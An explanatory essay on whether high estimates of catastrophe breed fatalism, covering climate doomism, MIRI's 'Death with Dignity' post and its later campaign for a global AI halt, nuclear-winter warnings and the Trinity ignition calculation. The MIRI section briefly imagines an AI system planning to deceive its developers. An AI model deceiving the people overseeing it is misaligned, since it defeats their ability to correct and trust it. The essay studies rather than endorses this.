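It's hard to tell how often this happens, since the surveys don't follow people from before a deadline to after it. In all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, the share of people who think they would be failing future generations by not acting fell. Audience fatigue might explain part of the drop, but so might inflation, wars and disappointment with governments. In Switzerland, where 29% now say it is too late, an Ipsos analyst quoted by Swissinfo (2026) sees "a worrying rise in climate fatalism".

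Alarming declarations don't seem to have made climate fatalism common in Canada. In a July 2025 interview, the environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost. A few weeks later, Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* surveyed 1,431 Canadians and put the share of doomers at only 11–12%. Without a similar survey from before the interview, though, nobody can say whether Suzuki changed any minds.

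### Doomism or understatement

Many climate scientists and scholars now regard doomism itself as a danger. *I have no future* (2025) argues that doomism is scientifically wrong, since people can still limit warming, and that the despair it creates undermines action. The climate scientist Michael Mann adds that polluters benefit from doomism because it sidelines people who would otherwise campaign against them. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* reports some supporting evidence. People who saw doom headlines as more manipulative had weaker intentions to help the environment, though this too is a correlation.

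The scientific half of this case is much stronger than the psychological half. Further cuts in emissions would clearly reduce warming, but the Australian panel gives little reason to think that despair usually leads people to stop acting. The philosophers Menges and Altehenger defend despair in *The Value of Climate Despair*, arguing that it can be a fitting way to recognise how severe the damage already is. An opinion piece in Common Dreams predicts that far more people will respond to a message of doom by fighting back than by surrendering, but presents this as the writer's conviction rather than a finding.

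Other scientists think understatement is the greater fault. In 2007 James Hansen, then at NASA, argued that "scientific reticence" was leading researchers to play down the danger of rising seas. The IPCC's report that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. Its 2021 report put the likely rise by 2100 at 63 to 101 cm if emissions were very high. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because restraint is a professional norm.

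Both complaints can be right, because one is about how bad the danger is and the other is about whether anyone can reduce it. A worse outlook can also mean that each cut in emissions prevents more damage. If damage grows with the square of the warming, holding warming to 1.5°C instead of 1.6°C prevents 1.6² − 1.5² = 0.31 units of damage, while holding it to 2.9°C instead of 3.0°C prevents 0.59. On that assumption, someone who expects 3°C of warming has nearly twice as much reason to prevent a tenth of a degree as someone who expects 1.6°C. The exception would be a tipping point beyond which warming continued whatever people did, but the IPCC's 2030 figure was not a tipping point of that kind.

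## Resignation and resolve among AI safety researchers

If high estimates of a danger make people fatalistic, the effect should be easy to see among AI safety researchers, some of whom think a catastrophe is nearly certain. They are an unusual group, though, because many took the job when they were already worried and thought they could help, and anyone who loses that hope can leave. The best-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

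### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would hardly try to solve the alignment problem, and wouldn't solve it. The problem is how to get very capable AI systems to pursue what people want. If the most careful companies held back, he expected another company to destroy the world about a year later.

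Yudkowsky put the chance of survival so close to zero that doubling it would still leave roughly 0%, and he recognised that this makes it hard to keep working. He therefore proposed a different goal, helping humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, the scale described in the section on single decision-makers. One point is one bit, or a doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, as does raising it from 33% to 50%.

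Measuring humanity's chance of survival in log-odds makes small gains look larger, but it doesn't change which of two plans gives the better chance, because log-odds always rise with probability. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, explains that a person facing tiny odds can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals, and that Yudkowsky chose to change the goal.

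The number of lives at stake also gives researchers a reason to continue. With about 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. This reason is much weaker for someone who counts only their own life.

Despite its name, the strategy was to keep working. Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to think that dignity meant accepting death, since acceptance wouldn't improve the odds. But he also wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking time off and trying a little less hard. He presented this partly as a sensible response to the same effort now achieving less. He didn't separate that reason from ordinary exhaustion, which could equally explain the change.

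Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against desperate gambles. A person who thinks every realistic plan will fail may start to assume something convenient, reasoning that everyone is dead if it's false. He argued that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only a 0.8% chance of being real. Yudkowsky thought survival was more likely to come from a surprise nobody could predict, and that people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation would be best placed to use it.

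Desperate schemes tend to do harm and take resources from better work. Yudkowsky rejected lying and other unethical acts for similar reasons, arguing that they wouldn't save the world and would make it harder for people to trust one another if a real opportunity appeared.

He did expect fatalism inside AI companies. He imagined managers carrying on after learning that their system may be planning to deceive them. They reason that the warning isn't certain, that their competitors are close behind, and that if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything about it.

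The post's date confused readers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, described it as "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke. At the end, Yudkowsky had an imaginary reader ask whether it was all a joke, answered "of course", and told the reader to decide by working out what was true. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that everyone on its research team was so pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the chance of a bad outcome between 66% and 98%.

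### Replies about motivation

Many readers objected to the slogan more than to the estimate. In a prominent reply on LessWrong, one reader wrote that the goal amounted to giving up, whatever the odds, and doubted that they would fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future.

Jeffrey Ladish made a fuller version of this argument in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plans for one of those draws, knowing it probably won't come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better mindset. The phrase "dying with dignity" reminded him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, which he found demotivating.

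Several commenters replied that card players can identify their outs, but people facing advanced AI can't. Someone who wrongly believes that only one drastic plan could work may carry it out and ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. Another commenter pointed out that a hundred people playing to different outs could easily interfere with one another. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he didn't know of any. He was more worried that people would stop looking for good plans.

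Ladish meant his slogan to prevent despair and Yudkowsky meant his to prevent wishful thinking, but neither tested whether his slogan worked. A colleague of Yudkowsky's suggested trying several ways of thinking about the odds and keeping whichever one helps, which is probably the best advice available without such a test.

### Replies about the odds

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post, objected that Yudkowsky was far too confident of failure. He still agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that no existing plan was likely to work without many changes, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone recognised the danger.

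One of their main disagreements was about learning from mistakes. Both thought people would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered. Christiano argued that people could still learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems before then, and that AI could speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He also thought MIRI's failures showed little about how hard the problem was, because society had spent very little effort on it and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

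A commenter on one of MIRI's later announcements added that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. The commenter feared that widespread hopelessness would discourage people from trying anything new. If so, a pessimistic forecast could be partly self-fulfilling.

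Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe, but Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about what a pessimist should do. He wrote that if things look doomed, it is better in practice to try to raise the log-odds of success than to bet on one particular way for the problem to be easy. They still disagreed about which research was worth doing.

### What is known about morale

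Evidence on how these estimates affect researchers is almost entirely anecdotal. Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was confident that the effect was real but unsure of its size. One LessWrong reader said the "Death with Dignity" post had made them cry, and asked how to cope. Another was motivated more by the thought that their family and friends would die soon than by the prospect of a well-paid job. Other writers have since published guides to "confronting doom" and a list of mental health resources for people who work on alignment, so clearly some people want help.

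None of this shows how common burnout is, or whether high estimates cause it. People who comment on a forum may have stronger reactions than those who don't, and people who give up may stop commenting. There seems to be no survey that follows AI safety researchers over time and measures their estimates, their morale and how much they work. Such a survey would have to track people who leave the field, because counting only those who stay would overstate how resolute researchers are.

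A high estimate of AI risk can change someone's private plans without reducing their work to prevent catastrophe. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. Growiec and Prettner's model predicts this impatience, but Soares has spent the same decade trying to prevent the catastrophe and now campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

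### What MIRI did

MIRI's founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. It began a major new research programme in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed" and that MIRI was looking for plans that might still work.

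The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI still thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. But by 2023, to the surprise of MIRI's leaders, the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. An article by Yudkowsky had been TIME's most-read page for a week, and the US Senate majority leader had opened a forum by asking participants for their p(doom).

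MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* summed up the change as growing pessimism about alignment and relatively more hope for an international agreement to halt frontier AI (the most advanced systems). But according to the strategy update, policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", and every other plan seemed even less likely to. The objective in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

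Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's greater strength was research. She expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

In their September 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. But they wrote that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built it yet and people can still prevent it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, likewise describes extinction as the expected result if researchers go ahead with today's methods, but says a sufficiently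 aggressive policy response could avert it.

This estimate is very high, but it applies only if someone builds the technology. Much of the "Death with Dignity" post assumed that someone would. A reader can accept all of the book's claims about the danger and still see something to do, which was harder for a reader of the post.

MIRI's governance team has tried to make the alternative more concrete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

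MIRI's spending is a rough measure of its effort. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, after MIRI scaled back. Spending was about $7.1 million in 2025, and the central projection for 2026 was $8 million. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the dip, since donations in 2020 and 2021 were large enough that MIRI didn't need another fundraiser until 2025.

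Near-certainty of catastrophe seems to have produced both some fatalism and a change of strategy at MIRI. Its leaders largely gave up on solving alignment in time, although MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but they kept trying to prevent the catastrophe. They were deeply pessimistic throughout these years, yet MIRI scaled back when it had no plan it believed in and expanded again after it found one. This fits the idea that people act on a high estimate of risk when they think something might work.

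MIRI is only one organisation, and most of the evidence for its motives comes from its own announcements. It also exists to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, so its staff had stronger reasons than most people to look for another plan. An executive who became equally pessimistic about alignment might instead conclude that someone will build the technology anyway.

MIRI's continued effort doesn't show that the new strategy is working either. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI considered it too early to judge the book's effect, and governments have not agreed to a halt. A commenter on the 2024 update also pointed out that if alignment research appears to make good progress, people may stop believing MIRI's other warnings, as they may stop believing climate campaigners whose deadlines have passed.

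### Is the problem fixable?

MIRI was still expanding its campaign in 2026. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news service with daily commentary, and reported six new governance papers and a newspaper article calling for the United States to lead a global halt. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, gave away 1,000 copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and asked for as much help as they could get.

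People with lower estimates have reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He said this figure was imprecise and reflected unresolved, basic disagreements about AI. He doubted that anyone would resolve them before it was too late to change course, so he wanted to pause AI development now. His view was not fatalistic, because he thought that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

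Irving and MIRI's leaders disagree about how likely disaster is, but both think people can still prevent it by stopping or pausing AI development. Someone can have almost no hope that researchers can make superintelligence safe and still think a stop or pause is worth fighting for.

Other researchers have responded by leaving. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the AI industry in September 2026. In the commentary blog post *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*, Quoth the Raven (2026) reports that Coxon considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought competition made real restraint difficult without wider coordination. Coxon warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about it.

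Coxon's departure isn't good evidence of fatalism. A researcher may leave an AI company because they have given up, or because they no longer want to help it go faster and they hope a public warning will do more good.

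## Nuclear warnings: The Day After, nuclear winter and the Doomsday Clock

When MIRI began campaigning in public, it took up a method that opponents of nuclear weapons had used for decades. Two of the best-known warnings about nuclear war reached Americans in autumn 1983. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet, and on 20 November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. Both were mainly meant to convince people that a nuclear war would be worse than they thought, which in the precaution rule means a larger loss L, not a higher probability. The Doomsday Clock, a much older warning, represents how near a disaster is, but it doesn't give a probability.

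### The film and its audience

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a record for a television film, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Both sides of the debate over nuclear weapons expected it to have a large effect. Campaigners for a freeze on new weapons organised viewing parties. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and the White House communications director feared it would leave people feeling hopeless. Some doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers.

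The telephone hotlines stayed largely quiet. A George Washington University poll found that support for the freeze hadn't changed. This may be partly because as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured it in 1982. Overpeck also mentions a poll in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after the film than before, and fewer thought war was likely.

The film may also have had effects that questions about policy did not measure. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had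 seen the film.

This finding fits poorly with the theory that fear without efficacy leads people to give up, as does the climate experiment in which people imagined a bad future. But intentions are weak evidence of action, and many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute those changes to the publicity around it. Other news could also have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

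National polls suggest that Americans' worry about nuclear war had nearly peaked before the film and Sagan's announcement. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that the share who worried "a lot" rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September, after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner. In early December, after the film and the announcement, it was 60%. The share who thought a nuclear war was likely had peaked in 1982.

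Worry and despair also seem to be distinct. Powell describes a study by Diamond and Bachman of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part in it, while those who thought annihilation was likely and humanity's survival unlikely were less so. The two attitudes were uncorrelated. As with the climate surveys, we can't tell whether despair made students withdraw from politics or whether students who were already disengaged were quicker to despair.

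People who took the warnings seriously could do little about them. Sagan's magazine article included a box suggesting that readers write to the American and Soviet leaders. After the film, the ABC presenter Ted Koppel asked Secretary of State George Shultz what ordinary citizens could do, and Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies.

### Reagan's response

President Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October, before it aired. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, and people sometimes give the film part of the credit.

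Reagan's diary doesn't support a simple version of this story. In October, he concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" and use it to argue for what his administration was already doing. He went ahead with new missiles in Europe, believing they would push the Soviet Union back into negotiations. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

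Reagan also wrote in his memoirs that he ordered faster research on missile defence after realising that some people in both countries' armed forces thought a nuclear war could be won. He had announced that programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, before he saw the film. In a radio address in April 1982, he had said that a nuclear war couldn't be won and must never be fought. The film may have strengthened convictions he already held.

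Several other events could explain Reagan's turn towards arms control. In early November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Overpeck writes that the Soviet military nearly mistook it for a first strike, though historians disagree about how close this came to war. On 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. That day he also attended a briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he found "most sobering". All of this happened within six weeks of his seeing the film, so we can't tell from the dates which event mattered most.

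None of these events can explain why the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty. Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, was willing to make large cuts. The most plausible account is that Reagan had long dreaded nuclear war, the events of 1983 increased that dread, and Gorbachev made it possible for Reagan to act on it through a treaty.

Until then, the same dread had been an argument for more weapons. Someone who thinks only a strong deterrent prevents war has more reason to want one when war looks worse. Overpeck describes two families, one for disarmament and one against, who appeared on a television news programme about the film. Both families saw the film as an argument against deterrence, and both came away more convinced of what they already believed.

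### How a war could cause a winter

The theory of nuclear winter depends on a chain of events:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires produce soot, and the hottest ones lift it many kilometres.
3. Soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain that would wash it out, so it can stay there for years.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the upper atmosphere and leaves the ground dark and cold.
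5. Crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

In 1983, Sagan and four colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated the effects of nuclear war on the climate. Powell reports that in their baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight at the ground fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures fell to −25°C. Sagan considered the results too urgent to wait for journal publication, so he hired a public relations firm and described them in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with 80 million readers, before the paper appeared in the journal *Science* in December.

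He also argued that the theory should change military strategy. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that even a perfectly successful first strike could ruin the attacker, because smoke from the enemy's cities would spread around the world. Researchers now call this "self-assured destruction". Leaders who believe it would expect an attack to harm them too, which narrows the gap between their own expected loss and everyone else's.

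### The correction and its cost

The TTAPS calculation used a simple model that left out the oceans, whose stored heat would keep the land warmer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a more realistic model gave much milder cooling, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still considered the effects serious. A few degrees of cooling in the growing season can destroy a harvest, so even the milder cooling could cause a famine.

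The early overestimate gave critics a lasting argument, but many of them had attacked the theory before the estimate was corrected. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Yet Ross notes that Teller didn't directly deny that the climate might cool, and argued only that the effect was too uncertain. *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that seems to predate the correction, called the theory a political misuse of science and compared it to earlier predictions of disaster from overpopulation. Sagan's publicity campaign probably made the charge of political misuse easier to believe.

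Government scientists had privately reached results similar to the original estimate, so it was not just a campaigner's exaggeration. A National Security Archive announcement, republished by Portside (2024), describes a 1983 internal study at Teller's own laboratory. The study found that a full-scale war could block at least 90% of the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere and cool the continents by up to 30°C.

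Sagan's reputation suffered more clearly in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests in southern Asia. The smoke stayed too low, and the prediction failed. Nobody seems to have measured how much either episode reduced trust in warnings about nuclear war.

### What governments made of it

American officials took the theory of nuclear winter seriously but changed little. In 1986 the GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Nuclear Winter* that the theory was plausible but that the war scenarios, fire behaviour and climate models were all very uncertain. A 1985 study for the Pentagon questioned whether plans for civil defence, targeting and strategy still made sense. But the agency responsible for civil defence told reporters that it hadn't examined the long-range implications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon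 of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

Reagan referred to nuclear winter in February 1985, when he said that reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to end in "no victory for anyone", as a Retro Report documentary shows. The next month, the Defense Department told Congress that the theory strengthened the case for deterrence, new weapons and missile defence, which was nearly the opposite of what Sagan had concluded from the same science.

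The Soviet response is harder to judge. Soviet scientists joined Sagan's conference by satellite and did their own research. But in a declassified assessment, The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), American analysts admitted they didn't know what Soviet leaders privately believed. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev later said the theory had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. This is the best evidence that the warning influenced a leader, but it relies on Gorbachev's recollection. He also had strong economic reasons to want a smaller arsenal.

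### The science today

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers began to study smaller wars with newer climate models. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) summarises a 2022 study which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had concluded in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan probably wouldn't cool the whole planet. The disagreement is largely about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 km and stayed up for more than eight months. This shows that smoke can reach the stratosphere, but not how much a burning city would send there.

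Congress ordered a review of the evidence, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee described four scenarios, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate their outcomes. It found that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Some also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely.

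The committee also stressed that uncertainty grows with each step from explosion to famine. Suppose we estimate the soot in the stratosphere by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square kilometre, the soot per tonne of fuel and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each of these four figures could be too high or too low by a factor of 2, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 in either direction.

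A leader doesn't need a precise figure to see that such a war would be terrible. In the threshold games, groups cooperated well when only the size of the loss was uncertain and badly when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. Nuclear winter involves both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how bad it would be or how many burning cities would cause it, so it is hard to say how far countries would have to cut their arsenals to be safe.

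### An experiment on retaliation

Ingram tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people more cautious. In January 2023 he recruited 3,000 people online, half in the United States and half in Britain. Half the participants in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter and spent a minute looking at two graphics on the subject, which noted that scientists disagree about its scale. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people. They rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

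| Country | Supported a nuclear strike, no graphics | Supported a nuclear strike, saw graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) |

Support was 3.3 percentage points lower among people who saw the graphics. Ingram describes his results as statistically significant. By an ordinary two-sided test, they are significant for the two countries combined, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the graphics had no effect. They aren't significant for either country alone (about 8% for the United States and 15% for Britain).

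Ingram emphasises a larger drop among supporters of the governing parties. Among American Democrats, the number in favour fell from 96 to 66. The national drop was smaller, at 27, because the number among all other Americans rose slightly, from 62 to 65. The message may have worked only on Democrats, or the difference between the parties may be partly due to chance. The graphics also included deaths from the explosions themselves, so nuclear winter may not be what changed people's minds.

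Less support for retaliation might not make a war less likely. Once a war has begun, holding back could prevent an escalation that kills billions. But if Russian leaders expected no nuclear reply, they might be more willing to strike in the first place. Ingram warns that deterrence could become less stable if the people making decisions in a crisis don't know about the worst consequences. Ross reports that a Los Alamos scientist told the National Academies committee he worried that fear of using nuclear weapons might restrain the United States but not its less "science-driven" rivals. As in the race models, an estimate does more to encourage restraint when both sides share it.

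### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and veterans of the wartime bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later, the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the time each year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

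The Clock started at seven minutes to midnight. Its safest setting was 17 minutes, at the end of the Cold War, and the board has since switched from counting minutes to seconds, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). On 27 January 2026 the board moved it from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons.

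These times can't be converted into probabilities. The board doesn't claim that a catastrophe is 12 times as likely now, at 85 seconds to midnight, as it was in 1991, at 17 minutes. It doesn't define exactly what would count as midnight or give a period in which it might happen. It also moves the hands according to whether leaders have taken steps against the dangers, so the setting is partly a judgment of their conduct. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, the Clock stayed at seven minutes.

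For the same reasons, nobody can score the Clock. If 2026 ends without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who gave it 50% gets 0.25. A setting of 85 seconds to midnight is compatible with either forecast, so it gets no score. The board can't learn from its record whether it has been too gloomy, and a government can't use the setting in the precaution rule.

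The Clock may still attract attention, but there seems to be no experiment on whether seeing it changes what people do. The nearest evidence is a 1986 study by the economist Joel Slemrod, who found that Americans tended to save less of their income when the Clock was closer to midnight. This fits Growiec and Prettner's argument that people who expect a catastrophe care less about the future. But Slemrod used the Clock only as a rough measure of how afraid people were of nuclear war. If fear did reduce saving, that fear could have come from the news that moved the Clock, and saving less does nothing to prevent a war.

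## Risk assessments that gave the go-ahead: the Trinity test and particle colliders

The warnings about nuclear war came after the weapons existed, but an earlier warning had helped get them built. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Franklin Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), the physicist Leo Szilard had written the letter, which mentioned a German physicist with close ties to his government and so suggested that Germany might already be working on a bomb.

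Before the Trinity test, the designers of the atomic bomb had to ask whether the explosion might destroy the world. They decided that it wouldn't and went ahead. Half a century later, physicists did much the same for particle colliders. In a go-ahead assessment like these, experts examine a possibly catastrophic act beforehand and conclude that it may proceed.

### A warning that helped start a race

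Einstein's letter did little at first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the American programme spent about three years under a badly run committee with few resources. British scientists had got further with the theory and sent a report, but the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Major support came only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew in from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The programme spent $15 million in the three years before that support and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

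Fear of a German bomb drove the work in both countries. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum launched the British programme, argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. They therefore wanted work to start at once, even if nobody meant to use the bomb. They thought the danger was high and saw an effective response, but that response was to build the dangerous technology themselves. A developer in the race models reasons the same way when it thinks its rival will almost certainly build the technology.

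The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building one. It had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, but its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". Ord still considers the race a sensible way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with a bomb, although signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German project.

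The American effort continued despite better information about Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. An essay in Truthout praises him for seeing past the project's "false urgency". Hardly any of his colleagues followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test, called Trinity, took place in July. By then the project had factories and thousands of staff, and the war with Japan to justify it. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, organised a petition asking the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it failed.

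### Would the air catch fire?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a great deal of energy. If that energy made neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this so serious that he took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) reports that the two men nevertheless decided to continue work on the bomb while others worked out the risk.

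Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did the calculation. He told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller was quickly convinced (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). However, nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei react (*Physics Today*).

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report called LA-602. It carries the date August 1946, a year after the test, though Bethe insisted that the answer was already clear beforehand. The argument compares the energy that the burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

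1. The explosion heats some air until nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy.
2. The fast particles from these reactions share their energy with the surrounding nuclei and electrons.
3. The hot electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei.
4. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot.
5. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

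The three physicists lacked measurements, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, that each fusion released as much energy as possible, and that all the energy stayed where it was produced. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and it was less than a factor of three at the most extreme temperatures they considered. But a bomb would have had to completely fission more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat enough air to such a temperature, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In a fireball large enough to contain that much air, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

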